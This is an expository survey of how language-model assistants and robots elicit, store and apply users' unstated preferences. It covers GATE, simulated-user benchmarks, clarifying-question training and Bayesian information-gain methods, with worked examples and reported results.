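# Eliciting user preferences for personalised language models and robots, and the limits of storing them as text

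## What a latent preference is and what it means to elicit one

Preference elicitation means finding out what a person wants by asking, showing options or observing reactions. Household robots and assistants built on large language models need it because people usually say what they want done but not how they like it done. An assistant that serves one person for months could learn these preferences and reuse them, but it has to learn them without tiring the person and reuse them only in situations where they apply.

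### One request, several correct answers

*Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) starts from the request "Get me something to drink with my sandwich". The kitchen has iced green tea, water and coffee. Any of them would satisfy the request, but coffee is the wrong choice if the user likes cold drinks with food.

In their notation, a user makes a request $x$, and the system has a set of candidate actions $A_x = \{a_1, \ldots, a_k\}$. The candidates that meet every explicit demand of the request form the correct subset $C(x) \subseteq A_x$. The preferred action $a^* \in C(x)$ is the one this user would choose. A latent preference is something the user wants but does not state in the request, and that determines which action in $C(x)$ they would choose.

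A robot that brings a sponge has made a mistake about $C(x)$, which a better grasp of language would fix. If it brings coffee, it has chosen the wrong option from $C(x)$, and reading the request more carefully will not help because the request doesn't contain the information needed to choose. When Hyk and Saisubramanian gave several language models only the request and the candidates, the models picked the preferred action in about 50% of kitchen tasks and 28% of tasks about where to put household objects. The users were fixed lists of synthetic preferences, so these scores measure how much the requests left open, not how real people differ.

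A single $a^*$ is a simplification. "Cold" leaves both the iced tea and the water, and the user may not care which. Open-ended work has no list of candidates at all. For such cases M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, use a graded version. They break a full description of what the user wants into details, give each detail $i$ a weight $w_i$, and value an outcome $y$ by the weighted share of details it gets right:

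$$U_u(y) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,\chi_i(y)}{\sum_i w_i},$$

where $\chi_i(y)$ is 1 if the outcome satisfies detail $i$ and 0 otherwise. Their task is image generation. Someone asks for a picture of a family at breakfast, and the wood of the table hardly matters unless the picture is for a furniture catalogue. Some omissions cost the user more than others, and the request alone does not reveal which.

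### Missing facts, general norms and average tastes

"Book a flight for my trip" also leaves things out, but without a destination the system cannot even work out what belongs in $C(x)$. *LHAW* (2026), which studies long tasks with information removed from the instructions, separates requests that allow several complete answers from requests that an agent cannot complete until it gets the missing information. *Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling* (Yoon, Kim and Kim, 2026) makes a similar distinction among the arguments that a language model fills in when it calls a software function for a user. Some arguments, such as destination and date, specify what the user wants done and change with every request. Others, such as cabin class, price range or a heater's eco mode, specify how the user wants it done and tend to stay the same for that person. A system can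 therefore discard the destination after the trip, but the preference for economy class is worth keeping.

Yoon and colleagues set three conditions for a latent preference: it can appear in several different functions, its value varies between users so that no default suits everybody, and it persists across one user's sessions. The first condition is stricter than ordinary usage, in which someone who takes milk in tea has a preference even if it affects nothing else. They need it because their experiments test whether a preference carries over from one function to another.

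General norms also fill gaps in a request, and a good assistant should mostly apply them without asking. *AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 ambiguous instructions for a kitchen robot, each paired with an unambiguous version and sorted by how the robot should handle the ambiguity. If the user wants coffee in "a mug" and the kitchen has a ceramic one and a glass one, the choice is a matter of preference and the robot should ask. Preferences account for 42% of the set, common-sense knowledge for 42.5% and safety for 15.5%. Common sense covers things the robot should do without asking, such as washing the vegetables before making a salad. The paper draws on the philosopher Paul Grice's account of cooperative conversation, in which speakers say as much as the listener needs and leave out the obvious. A person who likes vegetables unwashed therefore has to say so. In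 the notation above, norms help to fix $C(x)$, and preferences determine the choice within it. The line between norms and preferences varies from home to home, however. A family that never eats pork considers that rule obvious, but a newcomer would have to learn it.

Language models also arrive with tastes of a sort already trained in. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they favour, and developers then tune the language model to score well on it. The usual statistical assumption is the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, in which a person prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ with probability

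$$p(a,b) = \frac{e^{u(a)}}{e^{u(a)} + e^{u(b)}}.$$

If there is only one annotator, $u$ describes that annotator, but with thousands it is much less clear whom $u$ describes. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that when annotators differ and the model's input doesn't identify who made each comparison, the fitted $u$ ranks alternatives by their Borda count. This voting rule scores each option by its average chance of being preferred to the others.

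In an invented example of this effect, sixty annotators rank coffee first, water second and iced tea last, while forty rank water first, iced tea second and coffee last. Coffee wins 60% of its comparisons with each rival, so it averages 60%. Water wins 40% against coffee and 100% against iced tea, so it averages 70%. The trained model therefore brings water, although most annotators prefer coffee to either alternative. It also brings water to a user who wants iced tea. Borda can fail to choose an option that beats every other option head to head, which *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists among the known failures that RLHF-style training inherits.

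The proof assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can take any shape, so it describes what the training aims at rather than how a given chatbot behaves. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, objects to that aim because it serves an "average user" who may not exist. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, leaves open whether the goal should be an average, a subgroup's utility, an individual's utility or some robust aggregate. For an assistant with one user, the goal is that person's $a^*$. The proof also suggests a way to find it. Differences between annotators cause problems because they are missing from the model's input, and a note about the user in the prompt restores some of that information, provided the model has learned to use it.

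### Signals, stated and unstated

A user can reveal a preference explicitly, by stating it, or implicitly, through behaviour from which the system infers it. Gârbacea counts ratings, corrections and stated preferences as explicit feedback, and engagement, editing and the flow of conversation as implicit. Edits are hard to classify, since a person who deletes an exclamation mark has corrected the assistant without saying what was wrong. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents*, that explicit signals are informative but sparse, and that developers often fall back on implicit ones.

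Inferring a preference can take several steps. Yoon and colleagues describe a user who books a cheap restaurant, visits a free attraction and rents a compact car without mentioning money. To book this person an economy seat, an assistant has to infer thrift from three tool calls that share no parameter. Given the whole history but no context from the current session, GPT-5 scored about 53 out of 100 when the needed value had appeared repeatedly in past calls, and about 21 when it had never appeared.

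Yoon and colleagues use "latent" only for preferences that the user never states. Hyk and Saisubramanian also use it for preferences that the user reveals when asked, and their broader use fits a long-lived assistant better. A preference is latent when it is missing from the current request, whether the evidence for it is explicit or implicit. For example, if a user says on Monday that drinks should be cold and on Tuesday just asks for a drink, the preference for cold drinks is latent in Tuesday's request, even though the user stated it explicitly on Monday.

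### Uncovering a preference or helping to form one

Decision theorists worked on elicitation long before language models. They describe a user by an unknown utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how much the user values it. In *Making Rational Decisions Using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, Chajewska et al. (2000) ask at each step the question with the highest value of information, meaning the expected improvement in the final decision, and stop once the expected loss from deciding now is small enough. In *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, Boutilier (2002) treats the whole conversation as a single partially observable Markov decision process, a model of decision-making under uncertainty. The hidden state is the user's utility function. The system can ask a question, which carries a penalty and may get a wrong answer, or it can stop and decide. After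 each answer it updates a belief state, a probability distribution over what the user's preferences might be. Boutilier stresses that a good decision usually needs only partial information about a user. He also shows that a system that looks just one question ahead can stop too early. Suppose it is about to bring water, and would switch to green tea only on learning both that the user likes tea and that caffeine is acceptable at this hour. Neither answer alone changes the decision, so neither question looks worth asking. M R and colleagues applied the idea of valuing questions by their usefulness to a language model, training it to ask questions according to how much of the missing utility the answers recovered. In a preregistered study with 76 people, the trained assistant brought users closer to a target image with fewer questions.

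In Boutilier's model, the user already has a fixed utility function, and the questions uncover it. Behavioural scientists have reason to doubt that people always have one, and *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies their evidence to machine learning. In the 1960s, Philip Converse found that people who answered the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers, as if they had no opinion to report. Later experiments found people who chose A over B and then rated B higher. The paper distinguishes such non-attitudes, and preferences that people construct on the spot, from genuine preferences, which tend to hold over time and under different wordings, predict what people choose, and fit with related attitudes. It focuses on annotators who judge contested values. A taste for cold drinks probably passes these tests more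 often than a view on what counts as harmful, but an assistant asks about many things that its user has never thought about.

*Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) borrows from information economics to divide a product's features by what a buyer needs before having a view. A buyer can state a price limit when asked, may need pictures to judge a neckline, and needs an explanation to choose between viscose and lyocell. The study asked 25 people to imagine buying a sweater and to state a preference on ten features, and every participant wanted examples or an explanation for at least one. Participants could then state a preference in 85% of the cases where they had asked for examples and in 75% of those where they had asked for an explanation. However, the study counted any non-empty answer as a preference, and some participants may have answered only to be cooperative,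 a problem Converse's successors warn about. Asking the same people again a week later would have been a better test of whether they had formed preferences.

The difference matters for judging how well assistants elicit preferences. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) used a language model to play the user and found that models can generally uncover latent preferences in conversation, though success varied widely by task. Saracay and colleagues simulated shoppers who start with few formed preferences and form more only when the assistant shows or explains the right thing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when given the full preferences at the start. With these shoppers, the shopper and assistant together found it 27.6% of the time after five turns. The drop shows that the assistant searched well but did little to help undecided shoppers make up their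 minds. Because the simulation has assumptions about shoppers built in, the drop does not measure how much worse the assistant would do with real customers.

### Learning, storing, applying

To act on a preference later, an assistant has to learn it, store it and apply it. In Xu and colleagues' notation, the system uses the data $\mathcal{D}_u$ about user $u$ to form a representation $\hat{p}_u$. It then chooses actions with a policy $\pi(a \mid s, h, \hat{p}_u)$, where $s$ is the state of the environment and $h$ is the system's own accumulated context. The user's reaction adds to the data, and the process repeats.

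Errors can occur at any stage, and a final score seldom shows where. Hyk and Saisubramanian print a conversation in which the user wants no caffeine after 2 pm, but the stored rule bans it "after lunch". Someone who eats at noon and asks for coffee at one would not get it. In a longer version in their appendix, the user says "after lunch", so the mismatch may come from editing the figure rather than from the model. Such an error is still easy to miss, because only a request between lunch and 2 pm would expose it. How much of a preference survives storage depends on whether it is kept as free text or in a format with defined parts that a program can read.

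Ruth, an invented user, has told her assistant that she wants cold drinks with meals, no caffeine after two o'clock, and fruit rather than crisps because she is trying to eat better. The first preference has a condition, the second a time limit, and the third a reason. Some weeks later, she gives the assistant two jobs.

She asks the assistant to put together the weekly grocery order. She didn't mention breakfast cereal or yoghurt, but she chose fruit because she wants to eat better, and that aim should guide the choice of both. An assistant that kept only "fruit over crisps" has no basis for choosing a cereal. The caffeine limit shouldn't affect the order, because it concerns when she drinks coffee and not whether she buys it.

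Then she asks it to plan lunch for guests. Her diet applies only to her, and the guests may like crisps, or a hot coffee at half past two. She might still want the table to look healthy. Her three statements are not enough to tell, so it should ask her.

Together, these jobs test the stored preferences on new objects (the cereal), new circumstances (the guests) and a new kind of task (shopping instead of serving). Hyk and Saisubramanian tested all of these in 55 kitchen scenarios, 41 of which differed from the examples used for learning. Some changed who was present or the time of day, some introduced unfamiliar foods or dietary limits, and some moved outside the kitchen. They report one pooled score for the 41, so a method that handles new foods but fails with guests could still appear reliable.

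The maker of Ruth's assistant may also replace its language model, so that the new model reads notes the old one wrote. Hyk and Saisubramanian tested this too, by giving each of their models the rules that the others had learned. Many rule sets kept working, and a few did better than the ones the model had learned itself, but the results varied with the dataset and the pair of models.

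## Asking the user in open dialogue

An assistant can learn a latent preference by asking about it in ordinary language and storing the answer. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into a method called generative active task elicitation (GATE) in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*. Later benchmarks and training methods address how well language models choose their questions and how much questioning people will tolerate, both of which GATE left open.

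### Letting the model write the questions

A person who wants a model to follow their taste can label examples or write a prompt. Labels are quick to give, but each covers only one case. A prompt can state a general rule, but the person has to think of every rule that might matter. With GATE, the model generates the questions and the person answers in their own words.

The program gives the language model the conversation so far and a short description of the domain, then instructs it to write a small, jargon-free question that would reveal the most beyond what the user has already said. The user replies at whatever length they like. The program adds the question and reply to the transcript, and the model writes the next question. When the system has to make a decision, the program puts the whole transcript into the prompt next to the new case, and the model estimates the probability that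 this user would say yes. The transcript is the only record of what the system has learned, because the program doesn't write a summary or update the model's weights.

The aim is a trade-off between effort and accuracy. Let $f$ stand for the user's own judgements, $s$ for the transcript, and $\hat{f}(s)$ for the model's predictions after reading it. A good questioner minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha\, C(s) + \beta\, A(f, \hat{f}(s))\right],$$

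where $C(s)$ is the effort that the conversation cost the user, $A$ is the distance between the user's judgements and the predictions, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much each counts. GATE never computes this quantity. The model just guesses which question is informative, a limitation that Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in the version they published under the same title at the ICLR conference.

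The GATE experiments, which were registered in advance along with their analyses, used GPT-4 and 388 participants. The model either asked open questions, such as what hobbies the user enjoys and why, asked yes-or-no questions, or invented cases for the user to judge. Each participant used one method in one domain for up to five minutes and then judged a fixed set of new cases. Depending on the domain, they said which of 16 articles they would read, whether stealing a loaf of bread was acceptable in 28 situations, or whether 54 strings looked like valid email addresses. The email task measures what people believe about a format more than what they want. For comparison, other participants wrote a paragraph describing their preferences. In the article domain, two further groups labelled real articles, which the program chose at random for one group and for variety for the other.

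The score was the probability that the model gave to the user's actual answer. A model that put the chance of a yes at 0.8 scored 0.8 if the user said yes and 0.2 if the user said no. The main measure added up the improvement in score over the five minutes, so it favoured methods that improved predictions early. On this measure, open questions beat every alternative for articles and emails, and matched written prompts for the moral questions. In the email task, however, only the version with invented cases did significantly better than no conversation. Open questions beat written prompts there partly because GPT-4 predicted slightly worse with the written prompts than with no information.

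The 2023 version reports that GATE beat written prompts in 7 of 10 comparisons on the main measure and in 6 of 10 on the final score. The differences in final score were often too small to be statistically significant. Part of GATE's advantage is therefore speed, which matters less for an assistant that will serve the same person for months.

Participants rated the conversations as no more demanding than writing a prompt, and as less demanding when they only had to answer yes or no or judge a case. They also overrated their own prompts. People who had described their taste in articles rated how well their description covered it at 5.3 out of 7 before seeing the test cases and 3.9 afterwards. One participant wrote that an email address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu.

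Li and colleagues later gave the same transcripts to GPT-4o. Open questions still led for articles but fell behind for emails. In one case, GPT-4 had asked whether an address should contain at least one full stop after the @ sign, and the user had said no. The user then accepted "user@domain.edu", as GPT-4 had predicted but GPT-4o had not. The paper treats the user's "no" as a noisy answer. But "no" can also mean that the full stop is optional, in which case the user was consistent and GPT-4o misread the transcript.

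Mixtral, an open model, did about as well as GPT-4 on articles but tended to get stuck on one topic. After one user mentioned post-apocalyptic fiction, Mixtral asked about little else. When the user tried to change the subject to running, it asked about articles on how running prepares people for emergencies.

In all of these tests, the transcript and the test cases concerned the same subject. The results show that free text can carry preferences from a conversation to decisions within one task. The tests did not cover transfer, which is the correct use of a preference in a different task.

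### How well models choose their questions

GATE's participants had agreed to an interview. In ordinary use, an assistant starts with a request and has to find out what the request left out. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* tests how well models do this, using language models in three roles. The user has hidden preferences and answers questions truthfully, but volunteers nothing. The assistant, the model under test, asks one question per turn and writes a complete answer to the original request after each reply. The judge checks whether that answer satisfies every hidden preference. The conversation ends in success if it does, and otherwise continues for up to 10 turns.

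GPT-4o played both the user and the judge. The assistants were four small models from 2024 or earlier, so their absolute scores are a poor guide to current systems, but the pattern in the scores is still informative. In a warm-up game of Twenty Questions, knowing what kind of object to look for made far more difference than which model was asking. Claude 3.5 Haiku found the hidden fruit in 90% of games when it knew that the object was a fruit, and in 7% when it did not.

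Success rates varied similarly between topics in the two personalised tasks, answering questions and summarising texts. With three hidden preferences, the assistants succeeded on 87% to 93% of medical questions but only 17% to 50% of shopping questions. Success rates for summaries with three preferences ranged from 44% to 93%. Adding preferences could also lower success sharply, as when GPT-4o-mini's success rate for restaurant recommendations fell from 90% with one hidden preference to 40% with two.

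One of the printed conversations shows how the order of questions matters. A user who avoids spicy food asked for restaurants in Mumbai. GPT-4o-mini asked about cuisine, then restaurant style, then diet, and this third question revealed the preference. After the user expressed curiosity about Indian dishes, Qwen2.5-7B asked which region, then which dishes from that region, then which festivals, and it asked about diet only on its fifth question. Qwen2.5-7B's questions, like Mixtral's, each followed naturally from the last answer but together covered very little.

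Failing to ask was less common, however, than discovering a preference and then neglecting it in later turns or applying it only in part. Better questions would not fix these errors, because the assistant makes them after the user has answered.

Some of the successes are doubtful too. Three Claude models checked the work of the judge, GPT-4o, and found that it had followed its instructions in 74% of conversations. Because the judge rules after every turn and a pass ends the conversation, a lenient mistake on any turn counts as a success. On medical questions with three preferences, Mistral-7B succeeded 93% of the time and needed 2.3 turns on average, fewer than the number of preferences. Some replies may have revealed two preferences at once, but in other conversations the assistant's answer may have satisfied a preference it never discovered.

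### When asking makes the answer worse

Even a question that the user answers fully can leave them worse off. Li, Bose and colleagues (2025), in *PrefDisco*, measured this by comparing answers that followed questions with generic answers to the same problem. They took ten existing sets of problems in mathematics, science and social reasoning and paired the problems with invented users, each with a personality, a background and a level of expertise. A preference profile lists what the user cares about in the answer. For user $p$ and problem $i$ it is

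$$\mathcal{P}_{p,i} = \{(\theta_j, v_j, w_j)\},$$

where $\theta_j$ is an attribute such as technical jargon, $v_j$ is the value that the user wants, and $w_j$ is its weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The profile depends on the problem as well as the person. In the paper's example, Alice wants technical terms when she studies medicine for an exam and plain language when she is the patient. An answer $r$ then scores

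$$\text{PrefAlign}(r) = \sum_j w_j\, g_j(r, v_j),$$

where $g_j$ is a grade of up to 5 for how well the answer fits that attribute.

The study tested 21 models. Each could question a simulated user, a language model answering as a person with a hidden profile, for up to five turns. The models asked only 1.42 questions on average. In 29.0% of cases, the answer a model gave after this exchange suited the user less well than a generic answer. Adapting to the user lowered accuracy by 3.5% in mathematics and raised it by 3.1% in social reasoning.

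Under this formula, a user's truthful reply can lead to a lower score. Suppose a patient gives empathy a weight of 0.5, length 0.3 and jargon 0.2, and a generic answer scores 3 on each, for a total of 3.0. The assistant asks only about jargon, learns that the patient wants plain words, and rewrites its answer as a blunt list of simple facts. Jargon rises to 5 and length stays at 3, but empathy drops to 1. The total falls to $0.2 \times 5 + 0.3 \times 3 + 0.5 \times 1 = 2.4$ because the patient gives empathy more weight than jargon. After a single question, the assistant would have done better to replace only the technical terms.

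The loss in mathematics may have a related cause. An assistant that reorganises its explanation around analogies, for example, may drop steps it needed to reach the right result.

The 29.0% figure measures how often asking did harm but not how much, so asking could still be useful on average. The profiles are also partly guesswork, because a language model decided which attributes matter for each problem, and three people who checked a sample of its decisions agreed with one another only moderately. Still, models may do better if they ask more questions. When Li and colleagues fixed the length of the conversation, scores kept rising until about three to five turns, but most models otherwise stopped well before that.

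### Training a model to ask

Common training methods give models little reason to ask questions. In RLHF, annotators usually compare single replies, and a clarifying question looks worse than a complete answer if they don't see what it leads to. CollabLLM (Wu et al., 2025) instead has a simulated user continue the conversation for several turns after a candidate reply, then rewards the reply based on how the conversation turns out. A clarifying question can then be rewarded for improving the final result, even though it uses up a turn.

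In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) credit CollabLLM with improving collaboration with real people, but they criticise most work of this kind for ignoring how much effort it takes users to answer questions and how users differ. Their method rewards an agent for finishing the task, asking questions that are easy to answer, and respecting how the user likes to be asked.

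They start from tasks with precise descriptions, in software repair and web research. A language model shortens each description to something vague, which takes the software tasks from about 194 words to 11 on average. The simulated user keeps the full description and answers from it. The total reward is

$$R = R_{\text{task}} + R_{\text{asking}} + R_{\text{preference}}.$$

The asking reward gives the agent a bonus of 0.05 if the user could answer every question from the full description. The agent loses 0.1 for each question that the user has to think about and then cannot answer, and 0.5 for each one that would require the user to do work, such as inspecting code. The preference reward is a bonus of 0.05 for full compliance, with a penalty for each violation. The 20 preferences include one question at a time, multiple choice only, no questions at all, and questions in Italian. The agent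 trains on 12 of them and is tested on the other 8. It makes eight attempts at each training task, and training reinforces those that earn more than the group's average.

The table gives the results for one of the software tasks, which is to find the functions that need to change when the request is vague. Scores are out of 100.

| Model | Task score | Low effort for the user | User's asking preference followed |
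|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.8 | 36.6 | 13.0 |
| Seed-OSS-36B, before training | 38.6 | 43.7 | 69.1 |
| The same, trained on task reward only | 56.8 | 42.5 | 57.4 |
| The same, trained on all three rewards | 56.3 | 75.6 | 89.3 |

Training on the task alone raised the task score just as much, but left the agent worse at respecting preferences than before training. The full reward avoided this with almost no loss in task score. It raised the agent's average across all measures in both domains by 16.7 points. The trained agent's lead over GPT-5 was larger, at nearly 22 points, because GPT-5 averaged less than the untrained agent. The paper's abstract, however, presents the 16.7 points as a gain over strong models including GPT-5.

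Before training, being able to question the user did not improve the agent's performance on vague requests. After training, it asked at least one question in every vague software task, up from half of them, and still seldom asked when the request was precise. In a preliminary test without bonuses or penalties, the agent asked 4.65 questions per task, about half of them good. With both, it asked 1.10 per task, and 93% were good.

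These skills partly carried over to the harder job of repairing the software. The success rate rose from 29% to about 36% on vague requests, but fell from 56% to about 53% on precise requests, which left little to ask about.

### Preferences about the conversation itself

Every question takes the user's time and attention, and people differ in how much they mind. Some want the assistant to confirm each step before it acts, while others find this maddening. How a user likes to be asked is therefore also a preference, and often a latent one. Sun and colleagues reward an agent for following such a preference when the user has stated it. *PrefIx* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can infer it from the user's behaviour.

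PrefIx has 31 settings for 14 aspects of an interaction, such as how often the agent confirms, how much of its work it shows, and what it does after an error. The simulated user never states its settings, but one that likes a fast pace might put the whole task into one short message. The agent asks for confirmation and explains steps through tool calls, just as it would call a booking system. The log therefore records how the agent interacts with the user as well as what it does to complete the task, and graders can compare both with what this user would want.

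Four models, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2, worked through 283 samples with and without an earlier conversation that showed how that kind of user reacts. Their average score for fitting the user's preference was 3.28 out of 5 without the conversation and 3.88 with it, a gain of 18.5%. The gain was 32% for Gemini 3 Flash and only 4% for Kimi K2. The models also used their other tools slightly more accurately with the conversation. However, they were also told to infer preferences from it, and had only generic instructions when it was absent, so some of the gain may come from the instruction.

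The models adapted well to preferences about how much of their work to show, but less well to preferences about initiative, such as how proactive the agent should be. An assistant needs to follow this second kind of preference when it decides whether to interrupt the user.

The same four models also graded the interactions. Each was unreliable on its own, but the average of their scores was fairly consistent. Five volunteers scored 20 of the interactions, and the correlation between their ratings and the models' average ranged from 0.52 to 0.78, depending on the quality being rated.

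### What simulated users leave out

Simulated users make this research practical. PrefDisco covers about 10,000 scenarios and can test every model on the same hidden profiles, which would be impossible with real people. The GATE study by Li and colleagues provides an early check on the practice because it ran its comparison with both simulated and real users. The methods that worked better with simulated users generally worked better with people too for articles and emails, but not for the moral questions.

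Simulated users normally have settled preferences and report them faithfully. Neither was true of the participant who insisted on .com and then accepted .edu, or of the undecided shoppers that Saracay and colleagues tried to imitate. Benchmarks with users whose preferences are already settled therefore cannot show whether an assistant's questions help people form preferences.

The instructions given to the simulated user also affect the score. When *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* let the user comment on draft summaries as well as answer questions, GPT-4o-mini's success on patent documents rose from 64% to 100%. Real people fall somewhere between these two kinds of user, but no one has established where. The model playing the user matters too. Using the same trained agent, Sun and colleagues found that 75% of conversations were low-effort when GPT-4o played the user and 89% when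 GPT-5 did.

Simulated users also invent preferences. The hidden profile in the Mumbai example contained only the dislike of spicy food. When asked about cuisine, the user told one assistant that it especially liked Indian, Italian and Chinese food, and another that it wanted authentic Indian dishes. The judge ignores these invented preferences, but a real visitor who said the same things would probably mean them, and would expect the recommendations to reflect them.

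Unlike most researchers, Sun and colleagues tested their trained agent with real people. They asked 33 people with programming experience to repair software with one of three agents. Participants rated the trained agent 3.75 overall, compared with 3.45 for the same model before training and 3.79 for GPT-5, which solved more of the problems. In 79% of cases, they thought the trained agent asked roughly the right number of questions.

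But it also asked them more high-effort questions than the other agents, although such questions had been very rare with simulated users. Some participants complained that its questions were generic, or that it kept repeating itself when they could not supply a detail. These participants could see the full description of the problem and the correct repair, so someone who had only a vague complaint would have found the questions even harder.

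## Choosing the next question by expected information

A program that keeps a belief state, as in Boutilier's model, can calculate which question is expected to reveal the most about the user, whereas a language model that writes its own questions can only guess. The calculation requires a list of possible preferences and an estimate of how people who hold them would answer. Recent systems get both from language models or from data about other users.

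### Updating the belief state

The program has no direct access to the user's preference profile. With 15 attributes and five possible values for each, there are more than 30 billion profiles, far too many to consider one at a time. Many methods therefore assume that a simpler hidden variable $z$, such as the type of user, explains why certain preferences tend to occur together. The belief state then needs only a probability for each value of $z$.

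Let $\mathcal{H}_t$ stand for the first $t$ questions and their answers. When the user gives answer $v_t$ to question $a_t$, the program applies Bayes' rule:

$$P(z \mid \mathcal{H}_t) = \frac{P(v_t \mid a_t, z)\,P(z \mid \mathcal{H}_{t-1})}{\sum_{z'} P(v_t \mid a_t, z')\,P(z' \mid \mathcal{H}_{t-1})}.$$

A type becomes more probable if people of that type give this answer more often than other people do. The program can then predict the answer to a question $c$ that it hasn't asked, by averaging over the types:

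$$P(v_c = v \mid \mathcal{H}_t) = \sum_z P(v_c = v \mid z)\,P(z \mid \mathcal{H}_t).$$

To compare questions, the program measures its uncertainty about the user as entropy, $H[z] = -\sum_z P(z)\log_2 P(z)$. Entropy is 1 bit when two types are equally likely and 0 when the program is certain. The information gain of a question is the amount by which it should reduce this uncertainty on average:

$$I(c) = H[z \mid \mathcal{H}_t] - \mathbb{E}_{v}\big[H[z \mid \mathcal{H}_t, (c, v)]\big].$$

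A question's expected information is the average information gained over every answer the user might give, weighted by each answer's predicted probability. The program calculates this value for each remaining question and asks the one with the highest value. The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed the same measure for scientific experiments in 1956.

### Two questions with equally uncertain answers

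In an invented example, half of an assistant's users are type A, who like thorough explanations, and half are type B, who like short ones. Question 1 is whether the user wants to see every step of a calculation; 90% of type A and 10% of type B say yes. Question 2 is whether the user likes bullet points; half of each type say yes.

Half of all users say yes to each question, so each answer has 1 bit of uncertainty. Uncertainty sampling, which picks the question whose answer is hardest to predict, therefore ranks the two questions equally.

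Information gain separates them clearly. If the user says yes to question 1, the probability of type A becomes

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = 0.9,$$

which leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty. A "no" leaves the same amount, with the types reversed. Question 1 therefore gains about 0.53 bits. After either answer to question 2, both types still have a probability of 0.5, so that question gains nothing.

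The answer to question 1 also changes the program's predictions about preferences it hasn't asked about. Suppose that 80% of type A and 20% of type B want worked examples. Before any question, the chance that this user wants them is 0.50. After a "yes" to question 1, it is $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.74$.

Further questions provide less information. If the user has said yes to question 1, another question with the same 90% and 10% split gains only about 0.21 bits, and even that figure holds only if answers are independent once the type is known. If the new question rewords question 1, the user will say yes again, and the program will raise the probability of type A from 0.90 to 0.99 without any new evidence.

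Question 2 reveals nothing about the user's type, but it can still be worth asking because an assistant about to write a list may need to know whether this user likes bullet points. The value of information, which Chajewska and colleagues used, would count that benefit because the answer changes the decision. Information gain about the type ignores the benefit, but the program can calculate information gain without knowing how the assistant will use the answer.

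### Adding language models to the calculation

These methods are decades old, but they worked best where someone had already listed the relevant features. Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, used a language model to make the list. In their system, OPEN, GPT-4 reads a description of a domain such as news articles, names ten features, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranks them by importance. OPEN represents the user's taste as a weight for each feature and assumes that weights vary more between people for higher-ranked features.

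An article's utility is $u(x) = \theta \cdot \phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ lists the article's features and $\theta$ holds the user's weights for them. The Bradley–Terry–Luce model converts these utilities into the probability that the user picks one article over another. OPEN considers comparisons between two articles with two features each and selects the comparison with the highest expected information gain about $\theta$. GPT-4 then turns this abstract comparison into an ordinary question and writes two example articles to illustrate it. Updating the distribution over $\theta$ exactly is too hard, so OPEN keeps a sample of possible values. After each choice, it favours the values that make that choice more likely and draws a new sample around them.

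Handa and colleagues tested this with about 40 people in each condition. Participants answered questions for five minutes, then chose between *New York Times* articles in 15 pairs. As in the GATE study, the score rewarded methods that improved their predictions early. OPEN scored higher than every other method tested. Its score fell when GPT-4 chose the comparisons, and also when GPT-4 made the predictions from OPEN's questions and answers. The wording helped too, since participants did significantly worse when they had to interpret the raw feature lists.

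When GPT-4 made the predictions, however, open questions did far better than comparisons of either kind. A free answer can contain much more than a choice between A and B, but OPEN cannot use one in its calculation. It also keeps the same ten features throughout, so a reader who mostly wants chess news could answer every question without getting the chance to mention chess.

Austin, Korikov and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Optimization with LLM-Based Acquisition Functions for Natural Language Preference Elicitation*, let the features emerge from descriptions of the items on offer. Their system, PEBOL, keeps a separate belief about how much the user would like each film, restaurant or recipe. It asks a yes-or-no question, such as whether the user wants a children's film, and a small language model estimates how strongly each item's description implies the preference that the user expressed.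 If that estimate is $w_i$ for item $i$, the belief changes as follows:

$$\alpha_i \leftarrow \alpha_i + w_i, \qquad \beta_i \leftarrow \beta_i + (1 - w_i).$$

The expected liking is $\alpha_i/(\alpha_i+\beta_i)$, where $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ both start at 1. Suppose the user says yes to children's films, and the estimates are 0.9 for *The Lion King* and 0.1 for *Titanic*. Expected liking then rises from 0.50 to 0.63 for *The Lion King* and falls from 0.50 to 0.37 for *Titanic*.

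PEBOL is designed to find the best item rather than to describe the person, so its main rules for choosing which item to ask about do not maximise information gain. One, Thompson sampling, draws a random value from the belief about each item and picks the item with the highest draw. Another, the upper confidence bound, picks the item with the highest optimistic estimate. Both favour items that look promising or whose value is uncertain. GPT-3.5 then finds a short aspect in that item's description and asks whether the user likes it.

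The test used 100 items from each dataset and simulated users who each liked exactly one of them. A method scored 1 for ranking that item first, 1/2 for ranking it second and so on, or 0 if it was outside the top ten. After ten questions about restaurants, PEBOL averaged 0.27, while Gemini-Pro alone averaged 0.17 and GPT-3.5 alone averaged 0.12. For recipes, PEBOL averaged 0.17 and Gemini-Pro 0.16. When Austin and colleagues stopped including the aspects already covered in GPT-3.5's prompt, PEBOL's restaurant score dropped from 0.27 to 0.16.

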